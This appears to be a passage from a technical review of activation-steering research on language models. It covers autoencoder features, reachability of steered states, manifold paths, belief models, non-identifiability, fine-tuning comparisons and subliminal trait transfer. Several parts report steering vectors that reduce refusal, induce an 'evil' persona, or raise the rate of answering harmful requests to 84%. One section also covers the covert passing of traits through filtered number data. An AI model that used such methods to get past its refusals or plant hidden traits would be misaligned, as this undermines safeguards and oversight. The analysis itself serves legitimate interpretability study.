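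In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the positive and negative sides of a signed feature have opposite meanings. They sampled 150 signed features from two models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and gave two language-model judges texts from each side without saying which side was which. Among the 135 features on which the judges agreed, only two had clearly opposite meanings. For 64%, the two sides seemed unrelated, about the same share as for sides paired at random. The judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36% of the features, so the audit may have missed some opposites, but it gives little reason to expect that there are many.

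Pushing the same features up and down still had opposite effects on next-word probabilities, with an average correlation of −0.83 between the two sets of changes. For random directions the correlation was positive, meaning that both pushes disturbed the output in similar ways. It was also positive for pairs of nearly opposite features from an ordinary autoencoder. A steering vector that works in both directions can therefore follow one signed feature even if that feature doesn't represent two opposite concepts.

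### Learning features from the differences

An autoencoder can also learn directly from activation differences. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each positive activation with the most similar negative one, subtracted the two, and trained a small autoencoder on the differences. It had 16 features and no bias vector in its decoder. Its feature activations were non-negative, but a feature could still represent a decrease in something as easily as an increase, because the inputs were differences.

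One study used sparse autoencoders to break the contrast between medical and general answers into features, in Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The features included cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. Steering with the difference in means introduced a mixture of such topics, while steering with a single feature had a more consistent effect. Some of this consistency came from filtering the features, since filtering randomly chosen differences also helped.

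A steering vector can contain components that work against its purpose. One vector, computed as the difference in means between unsafe and safe answers, included components for declining requests or calling them illegal. Removing one of these components strengthened the vector's intended effect at the earlier of two layers in both models, but made little difference at the later layer.

This is good evidence that a difference in means can be a mixture, but weaker evidence that the parts are features the model uses. The autoencoder learned the parts from the same differences it then described, and later layers may ignore some of those differences.

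### What a large remainder can mean

Even a signed decomposition may leave much of a steering vector unexplained. If it accounts for 70% of the squared length, the remainder is 55% as long as the original vector, and steering with α = 5 adds 2.7 units along directions outside the chosen features. The remainder might lie along a dormant direction, or the set of features might be incomplete.

Jørgensen and Hansen note that an autoencoder's features are not guaranteed to be exhaustive. Chalnev and colleagues write that some concepts have no single feature, and that rare concepts may appear only in extremely large autoencoders. Autoencoders trained from different random starting values can learn substantially different features from the same data, so the part of a steering vector that one autoencoder leaves unexplained may have a simple description in another's features.

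Training makes an autoencoder especially likely to miss quiet directions, even those that later layers rely on heavily, because missing them adds little to its error. The direction in the earlier example separates kind and harsh reviews almost perfectly but has a standard deviation of only 0.1 within each group. If an autoencoder always used the average value along that direction, its average squared error would rise by only about 0.05, assuming equal numbers of each kind of review. Doing the same for a direction with a standard deviation of 10 would add 100.

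One can test the remainder in the same way as a whole steering vector. If natural states vary along the remainder as the concept varies across new examples, the feature set was incomplete. If they don't, and steering with the remainder alone still changes behaviour, a dormant direction becomes more likely. A random vector of the same length, decomposed with the same number of features, provides a useful baseline, because a 30% remainder means little if the random vector leaves 35%.

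## Whether steered states ever occur without steering

A feature decomposition describes the steering vector, but a separate question is whether ordinary text ever produces the whole hidden state that results from steering. If harsh film reviews steered towards praise produced the same states as kind reviews, steering would only move the model among states it already uses. If no text came near the steered states, steering would be moving the model to states it doesn't otherwise reach, though not necessarily by adding a new direction.

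### No prompt gives exactly the steered state

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt gives exactly the hidden state that steering produces. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero when the model's initial weights come from an ordinary random distribution, such as a Gaussian.

A steered state almost never matches a state that a prompt produces, mainly because prompts are countable. Each prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could in principle list them all, along with the hidden states they produce. These natural states leave almost all of the continuous space of hidden states empty. If we steer a state x along a direction s, at most one strength α makes x + αs equal to any given natural state y. A strength drawn at random from a continuous range therefore has probability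 zero of producing a natural state.

Researchers compute a difference-in-means vector from the same model they steer, rather than choosing it at random. A steered state might therefore coincide with another prompt's natural state because both depend on the same weights. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues start from the fact that hidden states are real-analytic functions of the weights, meaning that near any setting of the weights a power series gives their exact values. The squared distance between a steered state and another prompt's natural state is then real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, so one setting of the weights with a nonzero distance is enough to rule out the first case. They construct such a setting for every kind of prompt pair. To extend the result to trained models, they use a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues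 that different prompts almost surely still have different states after a finite number of training steps.

Someone could still choose a vector that turns one prompt's state at a given token into another's, by subtracting the first state from the second. But Mishra and colleagues prove that the two states almost surely differ again at the next token.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A hidden state in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 entries, so at 16 bits per entry there are at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible states. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 2,000 tokens than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. Mishra and colleagues leave the effects of rounding for later work, though a version of the model with weights rounded to 4 bits behaved similarly in their experiments.

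### Searching for a matching prompt

The experiments used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. One steering vector made the models refuse less often, and another gave them an "evil" persona. Mishra and colleagues tested each vector on ten prompts.

They first tried to work backwards from hidden states to prompts. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one gives the recorded state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural states in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time with steered states.

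That failure was almost inevitable. The first token has nothing before it, so it has only one natural state for each item in the vocabulary, and none of these states can reflect a persona or a request that comes later. The steering vectors came from tokens that followed a whole prompt. If someone added to the first token the change that a real instruction makes to a later token, the search would probably fail as well.

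When Mishra and colleagues accepted the nearest token instead of an exact match, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths. The model then answered that prompt in its usual way. The geometry of addition helps to explain this. The steered state x + αs is nearer to another token's state y than to x only if

2α s·(y − x) > ‖y − x‖².

If s is at right angles to the difference between the two tokens' states, this never happens, however large α is. The result suggests that the vectors have little in common with the differences between words, which is desirable for a vector that represents refusal or a persona.

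In another test, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 example exchanges before a request, with answers taken from the steered model. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama began to behave more like the steered model, but its hidden states moved further from the steered ones. In the other models the distance rose only slightly and never came close to zero. They conclude that examples and steering change behaviour by different means. This contradicts the belief-update account, which treats both as ways of changing how strongly a model believes that a concept applies.

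Total distance is a poor test of this, because examples change much more than the behaviour. Without examples, the steered and unsteered states at the edited layer differ by exactly the added vector. Suppose its length is 5, and the examples move the state 4 units along the vector and 8 units across it, because they also change the topic and lengthen the context. The distance to the steered state then rises from 5 to √(1² + 8²), or about 8.1, even though the examples moved the state 80% of the way along the vector. Measuring only the movement along the vector would show whether this kind of change happened.

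The same problem affects a smaller test in which Llama copied a steered answer word for word on request. Its states still didn't match the steered ones, but the prompt contained an instruction and a full copy of the answer, which would change the states anyway.

### Rescaled states are unreachable too

The theorem can't distinguish new directions from existing ones, because almost any edit gives a state that no prompt reaches exactly. Suppose a review's hidden state extends 2 units along a sentiment direction the model already uses, and someone multiplies that component by k. At most one value of k gives any particular natural state, so the counting argument applies again. A value of k drawn at random between 1 and 1.001 almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces. A push along a dormant direction also gives an unreachable state.

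An unreachable state can still be extremely close to natural ones. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a ratio of whole numbers, yet there are such ratios arbitrarily close to it. Natural hidden states may be much sparser than these ratios, and Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness for later work. Closeness matters more than an exact match for the later layers, since a tiny change in a hidden state normally changes their output only slightly.

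The theorem is relevant to what steering shows about prompts. Mishra and colleagues warn that making a model misbehave by steering it doesn't prove that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt.

### Straight and curved paths between days of the week

Measuring how far a steered state is from natural ones requires a description of where natural states lie. Many researchers describe them as lying on or near a curved activation manifold with far fewer dimensions than the full space.

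In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answers have a natural order, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curves for days and months were loops, while those for letters and ages were open. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities in the same way.

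The curve of hidden states closely matched the output curve. For ages, distances along the two curves correlated at 0.999, whereas straight-line distances between the same hidden states correlated with distances along the output curve at only 0.36. The gap was smallest for weekdays, where the correlations were 0.99 and 0.89.

They then steered from one answer to another by replacing the hidden state with each of 50 points along a path. Probability passed smoothly from one day to the next on the curved path, but on the straight path it jumped between non-consecutive days, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day.

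As a simplified example, suppose the natural states for the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 10. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes 2.2 units from the centre, so its midpoint is 7.8 units from the nearest point on the circle. The line therefore leaves the natural states, even though it stays in the plane in which they vary.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the steered outputs were by their average distance from the nearest point on the curve of natural outputs, so a lower score is more natural. Curved paths scored about 2.8 times lower than straight ones on average. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same four tasks, found almost no difference between curved and straight paths. The table also includes a third path from the follow-up, which a network learned from differences between the model's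 outputs. Scores are comparable only within each study.

| Task | Wurgaft and colleagues: straight | Curved | Oozeer and colleagues: straight | Curved | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The follow-up used the instruction-tuned version of the model, so it isn't an exact replication. Its straight and curved paths also barely steered the model on weekdays, with a day of the week as the most likely next word at fewer than 5% of the points along them. These paths changed the state only within 64 main directions, while the learned path replaced the whole state. The learned path's low scores on weekdays and months may be due as much to this difference as to its shape. Still, the tie between straight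 and curved paths shows that the advantage of following the curve depends on the details of the intervention.

The scores also measure only whether the outputs are natural. A path could give ordinary answers while passing through hidden states that no prompt comes near. Wurgaft and colleagues checked for this by starting from natural outputs and searching for hidden states that would produce them. The resulting paths followed the natural curve much better than straight lines did, with R² values of 0.47 to 0.78, against 0.23 to 0.42. However, they searched only within 32 of the directions along which the states for each task vary most, so they would have missed any dormant direction outside those 32 that could produce the same outputs.

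Weekdays and ages also have an obvious order, so the experimenter knows where the curve should go. Wurgaft and colleagues say that concepts such as refusal still need testing.

### Steering a guess about random numbers

A task with known right answers makes unwanted changes easier to see. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, including its mean and standard deviation. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the average hidden states for means between 300 and 700 lay on a curve.

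They then used the ordinary difference-in-means vector to steer states for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. The predicted mean moved as intended, but when it reached 500, the predicted standard deviation had risen well above 100. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

Spread-out predictions also occur without steering. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted standard deviation rose at the switch and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. The midpoint of the straight path might resemble a state the model passes through when its input changes. If so, steering would have produced a state that occurs naturally, but not with the input the model was given. Measuring the distance between the steered states and the states just after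 a switch would test this.

### How quality falls as strength grows

Most steering targets open-ended behaviour, for which nobody has a curve to follow. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead modelled how a vector's effects change with its strength. They took pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Their preference score is the log of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's. Their utility score is the log-odds that the model gives either answer rather than anything else.

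In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference rose roughly in a straight line at low strengths and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain this by supposing that steering moves states off the activation manifold, where later layers can't process them properly. They describe the loss with a validity factor,

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p),

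where α₀ is the strength at which the state is closest to the manifold, and L and p control how quickly validity falls. The two scores are then

preference = (aα + c)D(α) + b

utility = uD(α) + v,

with the remaining letters fitted to the data. For differences in means, these curves fitted very well, with average R² values of 0.97 or 0.98 for both scores in both models.

The preference curve has nine adjustable parameters when positive and negative strengths each have their own α₀, L and p, which makes a good fit less impressive. Curves fitted on one set of questions predicted preference less well on new questions. The average R² for differences in means fell to 0.53 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen, and on one Gemma dataset the curve did worse than a flat line. The utility score also counts a fluent answer as a failure if its wording matches neither prepared answer.

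More importantly, Xu and colleagues assume the manifold and never measure a state's distance from it. Curves of the same shape follow from the crowding-out that normalisation causes. If a state of norm r starts at right angles to s, adding αs and scaling the result to length 1 shrinks the original content by the factor

r/√(r² + α²) = (1 + α²/r²)^(−1/2),

which is D(α) with α₀ = 0, L = r² and p = ½. The component along s becomes (α/r)D(α), which is the preference formula with a = 1/r and with b and c equal to zero. For r = 10, the two quantities change as follows.

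| α | Original content that remains | Component along s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

If later layers took the concept from the component along s and everything else from the original content, preference would level off and utility would fall, as Xu and colleagues observed. The calculation is the same for used and dormant directions, so we can't determine from the curves which kind a direction is.

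### Moving steered states back towards natural ones

Another approach is to correct the steered state and see whether the effect remains. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic samples, in this case samples of a language model's activations. After steering, the diffusion model moves the activation towards natural ones in a way meant to preserve its meaning. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, steered with directions from a sparse autoencoder, this correction gave a better trade-off between concept strength and fluency than steering alone.

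The correction had to reverse a large change, because the steering vector often had to be at least as long as the activation. Adding a vector of equal length at right angles to the activation rotates it by 45 degrees.

The concept survives the correction, which is some evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the unnatural part of the edit. A perfect correction would remove movement along a dormant direction, since natural states don't vary that way. But a real correction may leave some of that movement, and autoencoder features already come from natural activations. Applying the same correction to a vector known to be dormant would show how much of the movement it removes.

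Later layers may also partly correct a steered state. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations sit in separate basins, and that successive layers pull slightly disturbed states back into them. On this view, a weak push has little effect because later layers undo it, while a stronger one works by moving the state into another basin. A state that looks unnatural at the steered layer could then look natural a few layers later, so it would help to measure the distance at both points.

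### A new direction or too large a step

Steering can produce an unnatural state by pushing along a direction the model doesn't use or by pushing too far along one it does. Suppose kind reviews average 3 along s and harsh ones average −3. Adding 6 moves an average harsh review to 3, the average for kind reviews, while adding 60 moves it to 57, far beyond any natural review. If the text breaks down when 60 is added, the size of the step is enough to explain it, so the breakdown is not evidence that s is new.

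The size of a step is meaningful only relative to the natural differences along s. In the earlier example of a quiet direction, kind and harsh reviews differed by just 0.4 units, so a step of 6 is 15 times the natural gap. A dormant direction would look much the same at that strength. A step of 0.4 distinguishes the two, because it moves a harsh review to where kind ones are along the quiet direction. No strength does that along a dormant direction, where kind and harsh reviews already lie in the same place. Tests at the strength that matches the natural gap are therefore more informative than tests at the strength that steers best.

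Even a step of natural size along directions the model already uses can end at a point where no natural state lies. The centre of the weekday circle is exactly average along every axis in the plane, so checking one direction at a time would find nothing unusual about a state there. Measuring its distance to the nearest natural states would reveal the gap of 10 units.

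## What behaviour and training can and cannot tell about the direction

Behaviour is easier to measure than the distance between steered and natural states. If a model responds to steering much as it responds to ordinary evidence for a concept, steering may be changing a quantity the model already uses. Fine-tuning a model towards the behaviour that steering produces also shifts its hidden states, and researchers can check whether both methods shift them in the same direction.

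### Steering as a change in belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues make the strongest behavioural case that steering changes an existing quantity. They treat a model as having a degree of belief that a concept applies, for instance that it should answer as a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept, while steering changes the concept's prior probability.

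The account expresses the concept's probability p as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at p = 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing the evidence are the log-odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence.

To derive the effect of steering, suppose that a linear classifier can read the concept from the hidden state x:

log-odds = w·x + c.

Adding αs to the state gives

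w·(x + αs) + c = (w·x + c) + α(w·s).

The extra term, α(w·s), doesn't depend on x, so steering at a given strength shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every input. A shift of 2 raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.28, from 0.5 to 0.88, or from 0.95 to 0.99, depending on where it starts. Probability changes fastest in the middle of its range, so plotting it against α gives an S-shaped curve.

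Each further example in the prompt adds less evidence than the one before, so Bigelow and colleagues model the evidence from N examples as γNᵠ, with q between 0 and 1. Writing a for w·s and b for the log-odds with no examples and no steering, the full model is

log-odds = b + aα + γNᵠ.

Suppose b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and q = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples before the concept becomes more likely than not. With α = 1 it needs 4, and with α = −1 it needs 36.

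### How well the account fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make a given statement. The prompt's examples paired such questions with answers that fit one of five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. The researchers steered the model with differences in means and combined 29 steering strengths with 25 example counts, from 0 to 128.

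For each persona, they fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and q to data from most of the steering strengths, then predicted the model's answers at the rest. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona took over. The fits were about as good in Qwen and Gemma models of similar size and in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, though the takeover point was harder to predict in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.91.

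The questions rule out the possibility that the vector simply makes "Yes" more likely. "Yes" matches the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so such a vector would help on some questions and hurt on others. A vector can make the matching answer more likely on both kinds only if its effect depends on what the statement means.

A correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because much of the data lies on plateaus near a probability of 1, where any curve that rises to 1 would fit. Most of the held-out steering strengths also lay between strengths used in the fit, which makes them easier to predict. Predicting the takeover point is a harder test, and the model did well on it.

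The account holds only within a range of steering strengths. In Llama, the range was −3 to 3 times the steering vector for the first three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 times for the other two. At much larger strengths, the probability of the matching answer approached chance (0.5), even after many examples.

### The same curves from a dormant direction

Almost any direction that affects the answer would produce an S-shaped response. Later layers respond almost linearly to a small enough push, so the log-odds change in proportion to α whether the direction is used, dormant or random. Converting log-odds to probabilities then turns the straight line into an S-shaped curve.

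Additivity is a stronger prediction, since it requires the same push to have the same effect after 50 examples as after none. But two separate directions can also have additive effects. Suppose later layers compute the log-odds of praise as x₁ + 2x₂ − 4. Natural film reviews vary along x₁, and examples of praise in the prompt increase it, while x₂ is 0 in every natural run. A 1-unit push raises the log-odds by 1 along x₁ and by 2 along x₂. Both pushes give S-shaped curves, and both add to the effect of the examples. They differ only in the value of a, which Bigelow and colleagues estimate from the data, so their model would fit steering along the dormant x₂ just as well.

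The classifier in the derivation leaves the same gap. It requires w·s to be positive, which is possible even if natural activations never vary along s. Bigelow and colleagues fill this gap by assuming s is close to the model's own vector for the concept, but the quality of the fit is not a test of that assumption.

This is also why similar behaviour need not mean similar hidden states. Mishra and colleagues found that examples moved a model's behaviour towards that of a steered model without bringing their hidden states closer together. This is compatible with the belief equation, which describes only a sum of effects on the answer.

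The fits also don't show whether the shift is the same for every input, because Bigelow and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over 100 prompts before fitting. Suppose two prompts both start with log-odds of −2, and each unit of steering adds 1 for one prompt and 3 for the other. Their average probability is 0.12 without steering, 0.50 at α = 1 and 0.74 at α = 2. The average follows a smooth curve, which hides the fact that one prompt responds three times as strongly as the other.

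One exploratory result fits poorly with a single belief axis. Bigelow and colleagues also computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. Even one example sharply changed the vector's direction, and the new vectors steered less well than the original when all were scaled to equal length. If examples only moved the state along a fixed axis, the difference between matching and non-matching answers should have kept roughly the same direction.

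### Can behaviour single out one vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no behavioural test can identify a steering vector. Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how a small push to the hidden state changes the logits, the scores that the model turns into next-word probabilities. To first order, steering with s changes the logits by αJs. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

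J(s + n) = Js + Jn = Js,

so s and s + n have the same effect on the output. All such vectors n form the null space of J. Unless it contains only the zero vector, infinitely many steering vectors give the same result.

The null space can contain not only inert material added to an otherwise correct vector, but also the difference between a used direction and a dormant one. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, J is the list of output weights, (0, 2, 1). Pushing the used third unit by 2 raises the output by 2, as does pushing the dormant second unit by 1. The difference between these pushes is (0, −1, 2), and J maps it to −2 + 2 = 0. We therefore can't tell the two apart from outputs under steering, but we could do so at once by recording the units in natural runs.

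Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts and scored the steered text with automatic classifiers. They compared vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated two vectors as equivalent if it was below 0.2.

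Adding a random unit vector at right angles to the steering vector made little difference. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Each difference in means was also compared with the first principal component of the same activations, the direction along which they vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d never exceeded about 0.25. The cosine of −0.54, an angle of about 123 degrees, was for sentiment in Llama, where d was only 0.19.

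### Weak points in the tests

The random vectors had length 1, while the steering vectors kept their original lengths, which the paper does not give. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a unit vector at right angles turns it by less than 6 degrees. The original and altered vectors would then be nearly the same, so similar scores would be expected.

In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector of equal length to the steering vector, turning the steering vector by 45 degrees, and measured the logits directly. The random vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering had. Vectors mostly in the null space would have moved them much less.

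They interpret this test differently, dividing that distance by the distance between logits steered by s and logits steered by an unrelated random vector. The ratio was between 0.47 and 0.73, which they take as a sign that adding a perpendicular vector is less disruptive than replacing s. But replacing s with a perpendicular vector of the same length changes the steering vector √2 times as much as adding one does. If all directions affected the logits equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is close to Qwen's ratios of 0.67 to 0.73.

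Two vectors will also get similar sentiment scores if neither changes sentiment much, so the comparison needs a baseline of unsteered text. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot scores for strengths from 0 to 3 and write that steering reliably moved behaviour in the intended direction, but they give no effect sizes for steered against unsteered text. These matter most for the sentiment pair, whose vectors have a cosine of −0.54. If both vectors are scaled to length 1 and effects add linearly, the second vector can match the first, the difference in means, only if its perpendicular part is about 1.8 times as effective per unit length. That could happen, but a weak effect from both vectors is a simpler explanation.

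Reversing the second vector would help settle this. A principal component describes the data equally well with either sign, and reversing this one changes the cosine to 0.54. If the original vector raises sentiment, the reversed one should lower it.

A small d also doesn't establish equivalence. With 100 texts per vector, an observed d of 0.19 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.47. When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the random-vector test in different settings, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to compute the vectors. They attribute these larger values to noisy classifier scores, but noise increases the standard deviation, which tends to make d smaller.

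### Is there a shared null space?

The null-space argument requires J to map some direction to zero, and for a steering vector to work the same way everywhere, J must map that same direction to zero for every prompt. A model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden dimension, so J's shape doesn't guarantee a null space. Normalisation does guarantee one such direction at the last layer, the final hidden state itself, because lengthening that state doesn't change the logits. But the final state differs from prompt to prompt.

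Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions with more than negligible variance, without measuring J. They found about 60 such directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions and between 116 and 139 in Qwen's 2,048. They treated the remaining dimensions as the null space and put its share at 94% and 86% at the most extreme layers. But 200 states can vary along at most 199 directions around their mean, so this method would produce a large "null space" in any model of this size.

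The measurement counts dormant directions, as well as inert ones, as part of the null space because natural activations vary along neither. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they have not shown that the quiet directions coincide with the null space of J.

Their general conclusion still holds despite these problems, because it doesn't require an exact null space. Very different vectors can have the same effect on the behaviour that researchers measure, even if they change other outputs. Cai and colleagues' eight mutually orthogonal sets of reasoning vectors are better evidence, since the first and last sets gave similar accuracy on a science benchmark.

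### Probe directions and fine-tuned directions

Fine-tuning gives further examples of different directions with similar effects. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compares directions from probes with directions learned through training. Its steering method applies a fixed probe direction at each layer with a learned strength. At each token, the strength is c·x plus a constant, where c is a learned vector, so it depends on the context.

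Hsu and colleagues compared this with two light forms of fine-tuning. LoRA learns a small change to a weight matrix, and ReFT learns a small change to the hidden states that depends on the input. They restricted both to one output direction per layer, which makes the directions easy to compare. For each of 11 tasks, they gave the methods only ten examples of the desired output and tested them on 50 new prompts. Some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B are shown below as percentages.

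| Task | Unsteered | Probe direction, learned strength | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a harsh film review positively | 11 | 94 | 94 | 95 |
| Solve programming problems in C++ | 0 | 60 | 63 | 60 |
| Reason step by step in mathematics | 24 | 92 | 80 | 82 |
| Write a personal summary | 33 | 68 | 71 | 9 |
| Answer harmful requests | 8 | 84 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the sentiment comparison by Venkatesh and Kurapath, this one has a baseline. The prompt only asked the model to rewrite film reviews, so the unsteered model rarely made them positive. All three methods were almost equally good at making them positive. Yet the average absolute cosine between the probe direction and the fine-tuned directions on this task was 0.03 for LoRA and 0.02 for ReFT. For two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the average would be about 0.01. Across all tasks and models, the averages were between 0.01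 and 0.05.

The LoRA and ReFT directions also had little in common with each other, even though both methods learned from the same examples with the same objective. Their average cosine was 0.10 on the film reviews and at most 0.19 on any task. (The last two rows of the table are a reminder that behaviour did not always match.)

These cosines compare what each method adds at a layer, not the total change in the hidden state there. An edit at layer 5 can cause layers 6 to 10 to move the state along the probe direction, even if the edit itself was at right angles to it. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) avoid this problem in *MetaSteer*. They train changes to a model's attention weights, then compare the average shift in its hidden states for each concept with the difference in means. The agreement varied between concepts. They note that a low cosine shows disagreement only with that particular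 vector and doesn't rule out some other fixed direction.

### When a random direction is enough

Hsu and colleagues also replaced the probe directions with random ones. With a fixed strength, the random directions had little effect, raising average accuracy over the 11 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B from about 19% without steering to 25%. With learned strengths, accuracy rose to 63%, compared with 84% for the probe directions. Averaged over the four models, random directions did about as well as probe directions on six tasks, including step-by-step mathematics and C++ programming. They did much worse at making film reviews positive or using elaborate vocabulary.

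A random direction can work because the learned strength contains information about the state. At each token, the method measures c·x, a quantity the model has already computed, and copies it onto the random direction. Later layers receive this copy, and training adjusts c at every layer until the copies have a useful effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, this means learning about 131,000 numbers. The success of such a method is therefore weak evidence about the direction it writes to, and may be better evidence about c.

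Natural activations distinguish the directions more clearly than behaviour does. Hsu and colleagues took prompts with and without each concept, measured how far the last token's state extended along each direction, and trained a simple classifier on that number alone. Averaged over layers and tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's accuracy was 95% for probe directions, 72% for LoRA, 69% for ReFT and 67% for random directions. The LoRA and ReFT directions tracked the concept hardly better than random ones, even though they changed behaviour well.

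This favours the probe directions in the statistical sense of "new", but the test suited them because the probes had learned from prompts built in the same way as the test prompts. The two groups of prompts usually differed in a fixed instruction, such as whether to rewrite a review positively or negatively. That regular difference in wording may also explain why random directions did better than 50%. The test shows that the probe directions track the instruction, but they could do so without tracking the sentiment of the review itself.

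### Learning a vector from number sequences

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a steering vector and fine-tuning do agree. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. In the standard experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes number sequences. Researchers remove any sequence with an apparent link to cats, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, but without the instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of answers naming cats as the favourite animal rose from 2% to 68%.

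Blank and colleagues computed a teacher vector, the average shift in hidden states that the cat instructions cause, and a student vector, the average shift that fine-tuning causes. The cosine similarity between the two rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instructions.

Adding the student vector to the original model made it express the trait more often. Setting the student's component along that vector back to the original model's value removed more than half of the trait. Removing the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers almost eliminated the transfer, even with the cat instructions still in place.

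That last result is the most relevant to whether the model uses the direction. The instructions are ordinary text, so the teacher vector describes a shift that occurs without steering, and removing that shift largely removes the trait's trace from the numbers. This shows more than that steering can change behaviour. However, the removal may itself have produced unusual states, and Blank and colleagues judged its effect by what a student later learned, which measures the teacher's computation only indirectly.

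The agreement between the two vectors is weaker evidence. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors instead of giving them instructions. The students' hidden states again shifted along the teachers' vectors, with cosines above 0.5, even though these vectors had no recognisable meaning.

A short calculation suggests why. Steering changes the teacher's logits by roughly αJs. Let H be the matrix that converts small changes in logits into changes in next-word probabilities. If the student starts as the unsteered model, a small training step that improves its predictions of the teacher's text pushes its hidden state in the direction

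αJᵀHJs.

The dot product of this push with s is α(Js)ᵀH(Js). Because of how probabilities depend on logits, this can't be negative for positive α, and it is zero only if steering has no effect on the probabilities. So training on a steered model's text tends to push the student along s whenever s affects the output. The calculation doesn't require natural activations to vary along s, so it applies equally to used, dormant and random directions.

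In practice the push along s is small, and whether it accumulates depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues transferred the cat preference with optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter, but not with plain gradient descent. The preference also failed to transfer when they trained all the weights instead of a small LoRA update, and the alignment with the teachers' vectors was weaker.

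The random-vector result also counts against a very large null space. The text contains no information about the part of s that J ignores. If 94% of the dimensions were inert, only about 6% of a random vector's squared length would affect the output, and a student that recovered exactly that part would have a cosine of about 0.24 with the vector. This is only a rough check, because real training doesn't follow the gradient exactly and the models were different. Still, cosines above 0.5 are hard to reconcile with it.

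### Edits that steering and fine-tuning cannot share

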